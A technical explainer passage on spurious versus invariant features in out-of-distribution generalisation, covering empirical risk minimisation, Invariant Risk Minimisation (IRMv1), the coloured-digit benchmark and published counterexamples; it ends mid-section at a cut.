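# Spurious and invariant features in out-of-distribution generalisation of language models

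## Invariant, spurious and random features

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a trained model's ability to predict well on data from a different distribution than its training data. Machine-learning systems often lack this ability because they learn statistical regularities from their training examples, and some of those regularities hold only for the place, time or manner in which the examples were collected. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so the classifier learns to label green images "cow" and beige images "camel". It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

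The same thing happens in practice. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes how Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network learned to detect a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Each hospital places the token slightly differently, so its position helped the network predict how common the disease was there.

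### Environments and risk

A *feature* is any property of the input, or of a model's internal representation of it, that a model can use for prediction. The green of a pasture and a word in a review are both features. X is the whole input, and Y is the *target*, the thing to predict.

An *environment* is one source or condition of data collection, such as a hospital, a year or a website. Each environment $e$ has its own joint distribution $P^e(X,Y)$, which describes how often each input $X$ occurs with each target $Y$. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets, where the task is the same but vocabulary, style and local biases differ. A *distribution shift* is a change of distribution between training and use, and data from the changed distribution are *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

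The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

The loss function ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. If ℓ is 1 for every mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate.

Ordinary training ignores where an example came from. It pools all n training examples and looks for the predictor with the lowest average loss, a procedure known as *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM):

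$$\min_f\ \frac{\ell(f(x_1),y_1)+\ell(f(x_2),y_2)+\cdots+\ell(f(x_n),y_n)}{n}$$

Researchers commonly shuffle data before splitting them into a training set and a test set. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that both sets would look alike. Shuffling makes the test set a fair sample of the training distribution, but it also removes the information about which patterns vary from writer to writer.

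For OOD generalisation the quantity of interest is the worst case over all the environments under consideration, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

A predictor's OOD risk is its highest risk across all environments, including those from which nobody has collected data. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) notes that this maximum therefore cannot be evaluated from training data alone. Any method that aims for low OOD risk needs some assumption about how the unseen environments resemble the seen ones.

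### Three kinds of feature

The usual assumption is that some features keep their meaning everywhere. A feature φ(X) is *invariant* if its relation to the target is the same in every environment considered:

$$P^e(Y \mid \phi(X)=h) = P^{e'}(Y \mid \phi(X)=h)$$

for every pair of environments e and e′ and every value h that occurs in both. Put differently, once the value of the feature is known, learning which environment the example came from adds nothing about the target. Arjovsky and colleagues ask only that the average of Y given the feature stay the same, a weaker condition in general, though for a target with two values the two conditions coincide.

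A *spurious* feature also predicts the target in the training data, but its relation to the target changes between environments. A prediction rule that relies on one is a *shortcut*. A *random* feature is unrelated to the target in every environment and is useful only for memorising individual training examples.

A random feature is technically invariant, because its lack of relation to the label is the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar point about predicting from no features at all, which is invariant but nearly useless. It is convenient to reserve "invariant" for features that also help predict the label.

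The three-way split comes from work on Invariant Risk Minimisation (IRM), a training method that seeks a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Earlier analyses of IRM dealt with invariant and spurious features. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) added a large number of purely random features to study models with more features than examples. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead counts sampling noise among the sources of spurious correlation. However, adding more examples from the training sources weakens chance patterns but not correlations that really exist in those sources.

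### A film-review example

Suppose a model reads a film review and has to finish it with a verdict, "good" or "bad". The training reviews come in equal numbers from two websites, A and B, and on each site half the verdicts are "good". Three features are available.

The evaluative wording ("gripping", "a mess") matches the verdict 75% of the time on every site. The match is imperfect because reviewers hedge, joke and change their minds in the last line. The lead actor's name also helps predict the verdict, because some actors appear mostly in films that reviewers like and others mostly in films they pan. The name matches the verdict 90% of the time on site A and 70% of the time on site B. Each review also has a unique document number, assigned without regard to its content.

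After training, the model is applied to a third site, C, where tastes differ and the same names agree with the verdict only 10% of the time.

| Rule | Site A | Site B | A and B pooled | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the wording | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the actor | 90% | 70% | 80% | 10% |
| Look up the memorised document number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

On the pooled data, predicting from the actor is correct in (90 + 70) / 2 = 80% of cases, five percentage points better than predicting from the wording. If ERM had to choose between those two features, it would choose the actor, and the resulting model would do far worse than chance on site C. Over all three sites, the worst-case error is 90% for the actor and 25% for the wording.

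A model with access to both features is no more accurate than one that uses the actor alone, at least if the two features err independently given the verdict. In the pooled data, the wording gives odds of 3 to 1 for the verdict it favours, and the actor gives odds of 4 to 1. When they agree, the odds multiply to 12 to 1, a confidence of about 92%. When they disagree, the odds are 4 to 3 for the verdict the actor favours, a confidence of about 57%. So the best predictor for the pooled data follows the actor in every review and uses the wording only to adjust its confidence. Its accuracy is still 80% in training and 10% on site C.

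The mix of data also affects which feature training favours. If site A supplies a share s of the reviews, the actor agrees with the verdict at a rate of 0.7 + 0.2s, which exceeds 0.75 only when s is above one quarter. With a smaller share from A, the same training procedure would favour the wording, even though nothing about films or language had changed.

The training data did contain a sign that the actor rule might fail. The actor's agreement with the verdict changed from 90% to 70% between the two sites, while the wording's agreement stayed the same, but pooling the sites averaged out this difference. Methods such as IRM try to use differences of this kind. The figures of 75% and 10% match those of a benchmark with coloured digits on which Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea. Site C corresponds to the benchmark's *reversed test*, in which the training-time correlation points the other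 way. Reversal is a harsh choice. If site C had only removed the link between actors and verdicts, the actor rule would have scored 50%, and the dependence on actors would have been harder to see.

The document number differs from both because it is useful only on the training reviews. A model with enough capacity can memorise the verdict for each number and make no training errors, but it can then only guess on new reviews, whether they come from site C or from A and B. Testing on held-out reviews from the training sites would reveal this failure, but a model that relies on the actor would still score 80% on them.

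### Invariant, causal and relevant

In statistics, a "spurious" correlation is traditionally one without a causal link between the variables. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 (4%) relied on the causal sense. In 44%, a correlation was spurious because it failed to generalise, and in 36% because it was irrelevant to the task. Some papers appealed to what a human would use (18%) or to social harm (28%), and many mixed several of these criteria. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) avoids the term because its use varies. The lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) instead call any correlation that survives the distribution shift causal.

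Invariance, causality and relevance are distinct properties. A feature is invariant if its relation to the target is stable across environments, and causal if changing it would change the target. Whether it is relevant is a judgement about what the task is supposed to involve.

A feature can be invariant without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Lighting the beach artificially would not change the tide, but the brightness of the night predicts the tidal range reasonably well and will probably continue to do so.

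Effects of the target are the more important case for text. A film reviewer may reach a verdict through writing, so that the words cause the verdict, or may begin with a verdict and choose words to suit it, so that the verdict causes the words. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the question of direction "vexed" and observes that the same task can often be framed either way. The direction need not matter for invariance. In the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse, the label generates both the invariant features and the environment-dependent ones. The two groups differ in whether the link from label to feature varies between environments.

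Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, call a set of variables invariant if, given those variables, the target is statistically independent of the environment. If no environment interferes with the target itself, its direct causes form an invariant set. So does a larger set, which Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) named the *stable blanket* in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*. It also includes the effects of the target that no environment alters, directly or through another altered effect, and the other direct causes of those effects. Kühne and colleagues prove that, in every environment, the best predictor based on the stable blanket has a risk no higher than the best predictor based on the causes alone, so leaving out the stable effects can reduce accuracy but never improve it.

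Effects of the target are invariant predictors only while the class proportions stay the same. Suppose the verdict causes the wording, and 90% of verdicts on a new site are good. Good reviews still contain positive wording 75% of the time, and bad reviews still contain negative wording 75% of the time. But a review with negative wording is now good with probability (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 75%, compared with 25% on the balanced sites, so the best prediction from negative wording changes from bad to good. Grunenwald and colleagues state this condition on class proportions, and balance their classes in an experiment where a film's genre shapes its plot description.

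For Arjovsky and colleagues, a predictor is invariant across all environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the target. Their environments include every intervention on the other variables that leaves the average target, given its causes, unchanged, so at least one environment will disturb any given effect of the target. Across a narrower set of environments, other features can be invariant too.

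A feature that helps cause the label is not necessarily stable by itself. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen show in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) that the complete set of direct causes gives invariant predictions, but warn that an incomplete set may not. For example, the adjective "delicious" helps determine a sentence's sentiment, but how often it agrees with that sentiment depends on how often "wasn't" precedes it.

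Relevance is the least formal of the three. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of an angler holding up a fish, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The label is "tench", a species of fish, so the angler is irrelevant to the dataset's label, though hardly irrelevant to the person who took the picture. Eisenstein suggests that the sentiment of a review should be invariant to the identities of the actors, though not independent of them. "Invariant" here refers to edits of a single text, so swapping one actor's name for another in a given review should not change its sentiment, even if some actors get better reviews on average. If an actor's films pleased reviewers equally on every site, the actor's name would be a feature that is invariant across environments, but most readers would still call it irrelevant.

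### Which environments count

A feature is spurious only relative to a set of environments. If site A were the only site, the actor's name would be an invariant feature with 90% agreement, and a better one than the wording. Adding two more sites just like A would not help show that the name is spurious. More generally, Peters and colleagues note that when all environments are identical, sets of variables that include no causes can also pass the test for invariance.

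Enlarging the set can also make a seemingly invariant feature spurious. If we add a site whose reviewers are so sarcastic that praise agrees with the verdict only 40% of the time, the wording becomes spurious too. Bell and Wang observe that requiring generalisation to all possible distributions would make every correlation spurious, and that researchers rarely specify which distributions they have in mind. Arjovsky and colleagues do specify them. If the wording determines the verdict, their condition excludes the sarcastic site, because that site changes how the verdict depends on its causes. This restriction seems sensible, since no predictor could succeed without it, but it is a choice about which changes to guard against and can't be derived from the data.

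A language model's input is the context (the text so far), and its target is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Ordinary next-token training is ERM on text pooled from many sources. In *Invariant Language Modeling*, Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) apply the scheme to models that fill in a missing word. They treat kinds of text, such as encyclopaedia articles, news and social media posts, as environments, and hold that in practice the choice of environments defines which correlations are spurious.

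## Coloured digits and Invariant Risk Minimisation

### Invariant causal prediction

IRM grew out of an older statistical method, *invariant causal prediction*, which also compares environments to find predictors that stay reliable. Its inventors, Peters and colleagues, start from a target and a list of measured variables, with data from several environments. They assume that some subset $S^*$ of the variables predicts the target by the same linear equation in all of them:

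$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e$$

The coefficients γ are zero for every variable outside $S^*$. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the variables in $S^*$. The variables can change in any way between environments, and the cause of the differences can be unknown, provided that nothing interfered with the target.

To find $S^*$, the method goes through every subset of the variables. For each one, it fits a regression and tests whether the prediction errors look alike in every environment, for instance in mean and variance. To be cautious, it reports only the variables that belong to every subset that passes. A variable from outside $S^*$ can get into the answer only if the test wrongly rejects $S^*$. If that happens at most 5% of the time, the answer contains only variables from $S^*$ with probability at least 95%. But the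 answer may be short or empty. With a single environment, even the empty set passes, so the method identifies no causes.

Peters and colleagues tried this on data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the knockout experiments than in the ordinary measurements, so a model with no predictors failed the test. Once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, which made the second gene a candidate cause.

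Searching all subsets soon becomes impossible. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and even a two-channel image of 14 by 14 pixels has 392 input values. Pixels are also poor candidates for causes, and Arjovsky and colleagues think it more reasonable to look for causation between the things a camera captures. IRM therefore trains a model to compute its own features from the raw input instead of choosing from a given list of variables. It requires only that the best prediction from those features be the same in every environment, so the amount of noise in the target may vary.

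### A regression with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce the idea with three variables, where $X_1$ causes Y and Y causes $X_2$. In the version with a noise scale e for each environment, the equations are:

$$X_1 = \text{Gaussian}(0, e^2),\qquad Y = X_1 + \text{Gaussian}(0, e^2),\qquad X_2 = Y + \text{Gaussian}(0, 1)$$

The second number in each bracket is the variance. The task is to predict Y by least squares, which means choosing the coefficients that minimise the average squared error.

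With one input and zero means, the best coefficient is the covariance of the input with Y divided by the variance of the input. For $X_1$, both are $e^2$, so the coefficient is 1 whatever e is. For $X_2$, the covariance with Y is the variance of Y, which is $2e^2$, and the variance of $X_2$ is $2e^2+1$. The coefficient is therefore

$$\frac{2e^2}{2e^2+1} = \frac{e^2}{e^2+\tfrac12}$$

With both inputs, $X_1$ already accounts for part of Y, and what remains is Y's own noise, with variance $e^2$. The difference $X_2 - X_1$ equals that noise plus the noise of $X_2$, so its variance is $e^2+1$. The best guess at the remainder is $X_2 - X_1$ times $e^2/(e^2+1)$. Adding this to $X_1$ and collecting terms gives

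$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{e^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{e^2}{e^2+1}\,X_2$$

The values e = 0.1 and e = 1, which appear in the sample code of Arjovsky and colleagues, give very different results:

| Inputs | Coefficients, e = 0.1 | Coefficients, e = 1 | Squared error, e = 0.1 | Squared error, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 0.0100 | 1.00 |
| X₂ alone | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.0196 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |

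Only the first regression is stable. When e is small, the noise in $X_2$ is much larger than the variation in Y, so the effect, $X_2$, is nearly useless for predicting Y. At e = 1, it predicts Y better than the cause does.

ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives $0.66X_1 + 0.34X_2$. Its average squared error is 0.34, compared with 0.51 for $X_1$ alone, so ERM reduces average error as intended. But in the quiet environment its error is 0.117, about twelve times that of the $X_1$ rule, and in other environments it can be far larger. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine an environment where something sets $X_2$ to a million. The ERM rule then predicts values of Y around 336,000, while the $X_1$ rule is unaffected.

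Invariant causal prediction would wrongly exclude $X_1$ here, because the errors of the $X_1$ rule have variance $e^2$, which differs a hundredfold between the two environments. Rejecting $X_1$ is correct under the strict definition of invariance, but least-squares prediction only requires the average of $Y$ given $X_1$ to stay the same, which it does.

### The two-level objective

IRM splits the predictor into a *representation* Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. (For regression, too, "classifier" just means this last step.) The objective is

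$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments. The sum is the ordinary training loss. The constraint requires that nobody could improve the predictions in any single environment by swapping in a different classifier on top of the same features.

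In the regression, a representation that keeps both variables violates the constraint, because the best weights are 0.99 and 0.01 in one environment and 0.50 and 0.50 in the other. A representation that keeps only $X_1$ satisfies it with a weight of 1. One that keeps neither variable also satisfies it, because the best constant prediction is zero in both environments, but its squared error is twice that of keeping $X_1$. Invariant Risk Minimisation selects the representation with the lowest training loss among those that satisfy the constraint.

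The constraint also has a reading in terms of probability. Under the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, the best unrestricted classifier outputs the true probability of each answer given the features. One classifier can be best in every environment only if those probabilities agree. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, accordingly writes the condition as

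$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$$

where E is the environment. Given the representation, the target is independent of the environment.

### From the objective to IRMv1

The objective is hard to optimise because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Every change to Φ changes the best classifier for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the objective, in several steps, with one that gradient descent can optimise.

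"Invariant Risk Minimization" first turns the constraint into a penalty that grows as w moves away from being optimal in an environment. The squared distance between w and the best classifier for that environment is an obvious choice, but it can grow without bound near the solution that training is supposed to find. Suppose Φ outputs $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and w gives them weights 1 and 0. At e = 1, the best weight on the second output is 0.5/c, which is 50 when c is 0.01 and 500 when c is 0.001. The distance therefore keeps growing as c approaches 0, even though at c = 0 the effect $X_2$ has disappeared from the representation and the penalty should be zero.

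Using the gradient of the risk with respect to w avoids this problem. The gradient is zero at the best w, and when the loss is convex and the classifier is linear, any w with zero gradient is also optimal. In the same example, the squared gradient is proportional to $c^2e^4$, which falls smoothly to zero as c does.

A loophole remains. Multiplying w by 100 and dividing Φ by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, but shrinks the gradient with respect to w. Training could reduce the penalty this way without becoming any more invariant. Since any rescaling of w can be absorbed into Φ, nothing is lost by fixing w in advance and training only Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear predictors a single number is enough, so they set w = 1 and let Φ output the prediction itself. The result is IRMv1:

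$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The number w is a dummy fixed at 1. The gradient of the loss in environment e with respect to w shows whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce that loss. For a classifier that outputs log-odds, a positive gradient means that the model is too confident in that environment, and a negative gradient means that it is not confident enough.

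The ERM rule from the regression, $0.66X_1+0.34X_2$, shows why the gradient has to be squared separately for each environment. The gradient is −0.22 at e = 1, where larger predictions would reduce the error, and +0.22 at e = 0.1, where smaller ones would. These gradients cancel in the pooled data, so ERM stays at this rule, but their squares add up to 0.097.

For a general rule $aX_1+bX_2$, the gradient is zero in environment e when

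$$e^2\big[(a+b)(a+b-1)+b(b-1)\big]+b^2=0$$

If this holds for two different values of $e^2$, the expression in square brackets and $b$ must both be zero, so $a$ is either 0 or 1. The only linear rules left are predicting $X_1$ and always predicting zero. Here, two environments are enough to eliminate every rule that uses the effect.

The penalty weight λ controls how strongly IRMv1 favours invariance over accuracy. At λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM. In this example, the $X_1$ rule achieves a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM rule once λ exceeds about 3.5, although the exact minimum still gives $X_2$ a little weight at any finite λ. The sample code weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error. It also estimates each squared gradient by multiplying gradients from two separate batches of data, because the square of a single noisy gradient is too large on average.

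Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on simulated data with ten causes, ten effects and three environments, in some cases with a hidden common cause. IRMv1 estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction, which tended to reject most of the true causes. But their guarantee for linear problems requires more environments as the representation gets larger, and they could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

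### The coloured-digit experiment

In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the experiment that became IRM's standard demonstration. It used a small network and artificial images, and its accuracies are now mainly of historical interest. But they built every correlation in the data themselves, so it is easy to see which features were available to the network.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* started from the handwritten digits of MNIST and gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. It then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so that even a classifier that recognised every digit would match the final label only 75% of the time. Finally, it coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

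The shape of the digit is therefore the invariant feature and the colour the spurious one. Accidental details of individual images serve as random features, since they can help a network memorise flipped labels. Over ten runs, the average accuracies were:

| Model | Training environments | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (as IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
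| Best possible rule using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mostly on colour, which predicts the label correctly for 85% of the pooled training images. Adding shape, the weaker feature, cannot raise that accuracy, as with the actors in the film-review example. ERM's training accuracy was 87.4%, higher than any rule based on colour and shape should reach, so the network must also have memorised some training images. Memorisation probably also explains why it scored 17.1% on the reversed test, rather than the 10% expected from a rule based on colour alone.

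Compared with empirical risk minimisation, IRM lowered training accuracy by about 17 percentage points and raised test accuracy by about 50. Its test accuracy was still six points below that of the model trained without colour, and it did better in training than on the reversed test, so it still depended on colour to some extent. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the relation between the model's output and the label still differed between environments where the output was extreme, and suspected that there was too little data in that range to estimate the difference.

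A model that uses only colour, with the 85% confidence that suits the pooled data, is slightly overconfident in the 80% environment and slightly underconfident in the 90% one. The gradients are +0.087 and −0.087, so the penalty, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.015. A model that uses only shape, with 75% confidence, has a gradient of zero in both environments and therefore no penalty. Its cross-entropy is higher, at 0.56 per environment against 0.42 for colour, so the penalty needs a weight of about 19 to give the shape model the lower total loss. In practice, researchers used far larger weights.

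### Training that ends in a constant

A model that outputs zero log-odds for every image also has no penalty. Its cross-entropy is 0.69, worse than the shape model's, so it isn't the minimum of the objective, but training can get stuck there. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reproduction, describes this as the most common failure. When the penalty weight was too large, the network's output became constant and accuracy stayed at 50% in every environment. Too small a weight gave a result similar to ERM, with accuracy above 80% in training and about 10% on the test.

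The penalty makes it hard for gradient descent to leave the constant solution. Halving the shape model's log-odds gives a model halfway between the two. This model is underconfident in both environments, and its squared gradients add up to about 0.008. With λ at 10,000, the penalty is 81, while going all the way from the constant solution to the shape model reduces cross-entropy by only 0.26 over the two environments. Along this route, gradient descent would first have to increase the loss by hundreds of times the eventual reduction.

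The usual remedy was to begin with little or no penalty and raise it later, presumably so that the network learns useful features before the penalty takes effect. *Fishr* (2021) lists the settings of the original experiment, which Arjovsky and colleagues picked by a random search over 50 trials. The penalty rose to its full weight of about 91,257 after 190 of the 501 passes through the data. Starting from the ERM solution does not guarantee that training will reach the invariant one. On a simpler problem with two binary features, *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) shows that the path between them often leads uphill.

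The reproduction also stopped training when accuracy was acceptable in all environments, including the test environment, and found no principled stopping rule based on the training environments alone. This matters for judging the method because the reversed test environment would not be available in a real application.

### How much the environments must differ

In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) measured how much the spurious correlation must vary between training environments for IRM to work. They kept the average agreement between colour and label at 80% and changed the gap in agreement between the two training environments. With no gap, nothing in the data distinguishes colour from an invariant feature. Once the gap reached five percentage points, IRMv1 did better than chance on the test set, where the correlation was reversed. Its accuracy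 kept rising as the gap widened, and came close to the 70.6% of a model trained on grey images.

Another experiment made the shape less reliable by using different rates of label noise in the two environments, while colour agreement stayed at 80% and 90%. When the noise rates differed by five points, IRMv1 still reached 70.4% accuracy. When they differed by ten points, as much as the colour agreement did, accuracy was close to 50%. With larger differences, it fell towards the accuracy of ERM, because colour was now the more stable feature. IRMv1 favours whichever feature varies less between environments, since it has no information about which one is relevant to reading digits.

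ERM does poorly on the original benchmark largely because of the label noise. When Choe and colleagues removed the noise, so that shape predicted the label perfectly, ERM scored 92.7% on the reversed test and IRMv1 91.0%, even after twenty times as many training steps. A model trained on grey images scored 97.9%, so colour still reduced accuracy somewhat, but IRMv1's penalty did not help. With the noise restored and colour agreement lowered to 55% and 65%, IRMv1 matched the grey-image model at 71.6%, while ERM reached 61.6%. IRMv1 lost accuracy with more classes, scoring 58.6% when each of the ten digits was its own class, compared with 71.9% for the grey-image model and 39.2% for ERM.

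Differences between environments can also reduce IRM's accuracy. If a representation reveals which environment an example came from, the independence condition holds trivially, because knowing the environment adds no information beyond the representation. According to *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the original coloured digits make it difficult to satisfy the condition this way, because the two training environments have identical label frequencies and similar colour correlations. IRM's accuracy gradually fell as the training data moved step by step towards a modified version without this protection.

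Choe and colleagues applied the same design to text. They removed the final punctuation from film-review sentences and added a full stop for positive labels and an exclamation mark for negative ones, with the same agreement rates and label noise as the coloured digits. Their model averaged the word vectors of each sentence, ignoring word order. ERM scored 71.2% and 81.8% on new sentences from the two training environments, but 30.4% when the link between punctuation and label was reversed. IRMv1 scored 61.4% on the reversed sentences, almost the same as a model trained without the added punctuation (61.5%). However, they chose the training settings that maximised the lowest accuracy across all three test sets, including the reversed one. The result therefore shows that suitable settings exist, but not that they would have been found without the reversed data.

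On the IRM paper's web page, last edited in April 2022, Arjovsky and colleagues wrote that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem", though they thought it too early to give up. Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's four inventors, now describes the evidence that it outperforms ERM as limited. Some of the doubts are mathematical. Within two years of IRM's publication, Rosenfeld and colleagues and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) had described problems on which it fails. IRMv1 is still a common baseline, for instance in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), which proposes a different way of training image classifiers for distribution shifts.

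## Two counterexamples to Invariant Risk Minimisation

### The coloured digits as two bits

Only the shape and the colour of a coloured digit help predict its label, so Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, replace each image with two numbers. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, $X_1$, stands for the shape of the digit and the second, $X_2$, for its colour. Each is a copy of Y whose sign sometimes flips:

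$$X_1=\begin{cases}-Y & \text{with probability } \alpha\\ Y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad X_2=\begin{cases}-Y & \text{with probability } \beta_e\\ Y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The flip rate α is the same in every environment, while $\beta_e$ varies. The original experiment uses α = 0.25, and sets $\beta_e$ to 0.2 and 0.1 in the training environments and 0.9 in the reversed test environment.

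IRM's general form allows any classifier on top of the representation, while IRMv1's penalty only checks whether rescaling the output would reduce the loss. We use "linear IRM" to mean training under the exact condition that no rescaling reduces the loss in any training environment. For squared error, a rule $f$ satisfies this condition in an environment if the average of $f^2$ equals the average of $fY$.

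Consider rules of the form $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, and let $a = 1-2\alpha$ and $b = 1-2\beta_e$, the correlations of the two inputs with the target. The condition becomes

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2ab = w_1a+w_2b$$

Two training environments share the same a but have different values of b. The equation can hold in both only if the terms containing b match and the remaining terms match too, so $2w_1w_2a=w_2$ and $w_1^2+w_2^2=w_1a$. If $w_2$ is zero, then $w_1$ is either 0, which gives the constant rule, or a, which gives the best rule based on shape alone. But there can be two more solutions:

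$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

Both of these extra solutions use the colour, and they exist only when $a^2$ exceeds one half, so the shape must agree with the target more than about 85.4% of the time. In the original experiment it agreed only 75% of the time, so linear IRM had no such solutions. Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied this derivation after Kamath and colleagues had found the extra solutions numerically.

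Their counterexample makes the shape more reliable. It agrees with the target 90% of the time, while the colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% on the reversed test. The losses below are half the average squared error:

| Rule | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss, 80% environment | Loss, 75% environment | Loss, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
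| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM with any classifier | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Constant zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives ERM's loss on the reversed test as 0.28, but the predictor it prints has a loss of 0.30 there. The ranking is the same either way.)

Linear IRM relies on colour more than ERM does, and has a higher loss on the reversed test. Its rule outputs 0.956 when both inputs are +1, and 0.294 when the shape is +1 and the colour is −1. The average targets in those two cases are 0.946 and 0.385 in the 80% environment, and 0.929 and 0.500 in the 75% environment. The rule is therefore overconfident when the inputs agree and underconfident when they disagree. An unrestricted classifier could correct each output separately, and the best corrections would differ between the environments, which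 shows that the rule is not invariant. Rescaling changes both outputs by the same factor, and the two errors cancel exactly. They also cancel on the reversed test, where the average targets are 0 and 0.976.

More training environments would not exclude this rule, because it satisfies the condition for every value of b. Linear IRM selects among the remaining rules by training loss, and this rule has a lower loss than the shape rule whenever the colour flips less than about 29% of the time on average. Increasing IRMv1's penalty weight moves the solution smoothly from ERM's rule to linear IRM's, so a stronger penalty increases reliance on colour.

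The damage is limited to confidence, because the first three rules in the table all follow the shape when the inputs disagree and so are right 90% of the time in every environment. The effect was also weaker in real training. Kamath and colleagues trained the small network from the original experiment on digits with these flip rates, using many random settings, and IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was easier to see in a network that processed shape and colour in separate branches.

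In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) trace the problem to the IRM condition, which equates two averages within each environment but allows both to change between environments. They propose requiring the average of $fY$ to be the same in all environments. In the two-bit problem that average is $w_1a+w_2b$, so only rules with $w_2=0$ satisfy this requirement. Their approach needs a stronger assumption, because the class proportions must also stay the same.

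They tested this on coloured digits whose shape predicted the label 90% of the time, using an improved optimiser for both methods. IRMv1 and the new method had almost the same accuracy on the reversed test (91% and 90%), but IRMv1's loss was much higher, at 0.47 compared with 0.29.

IRM can fail even with an unrestricted classifier. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two features that are each invariant alone but not together. One gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The other gives a slightly lower loss in all the training environments, so IRM chooses it, but its loss in unseen environments can approach 0.50, which is no better than a constant prediction. Sampling noise is also a problem. When they shifted the flip rates of three environments by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might, only the constant rule satisfied the linear condition exactly. A moderate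 penalty weight tolerates such deviations, but nobody has a principled way to choose the weight.

### How many environments a linear model needs

The two-bit problem has a single spurious feature. Images and texts have many, and Rosenfeld and colleagues ask how many environments IRM needs to exclude them all. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and it shifts the average of two groups of features:

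$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The mean vector $\mu_c$ and variance of the invariant features $z_c$ are the same in every environment, while those of the spurious features $z_e$ vary. The model receives an input x computed from both groups of features without losing information. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective, not a shortage of examples.

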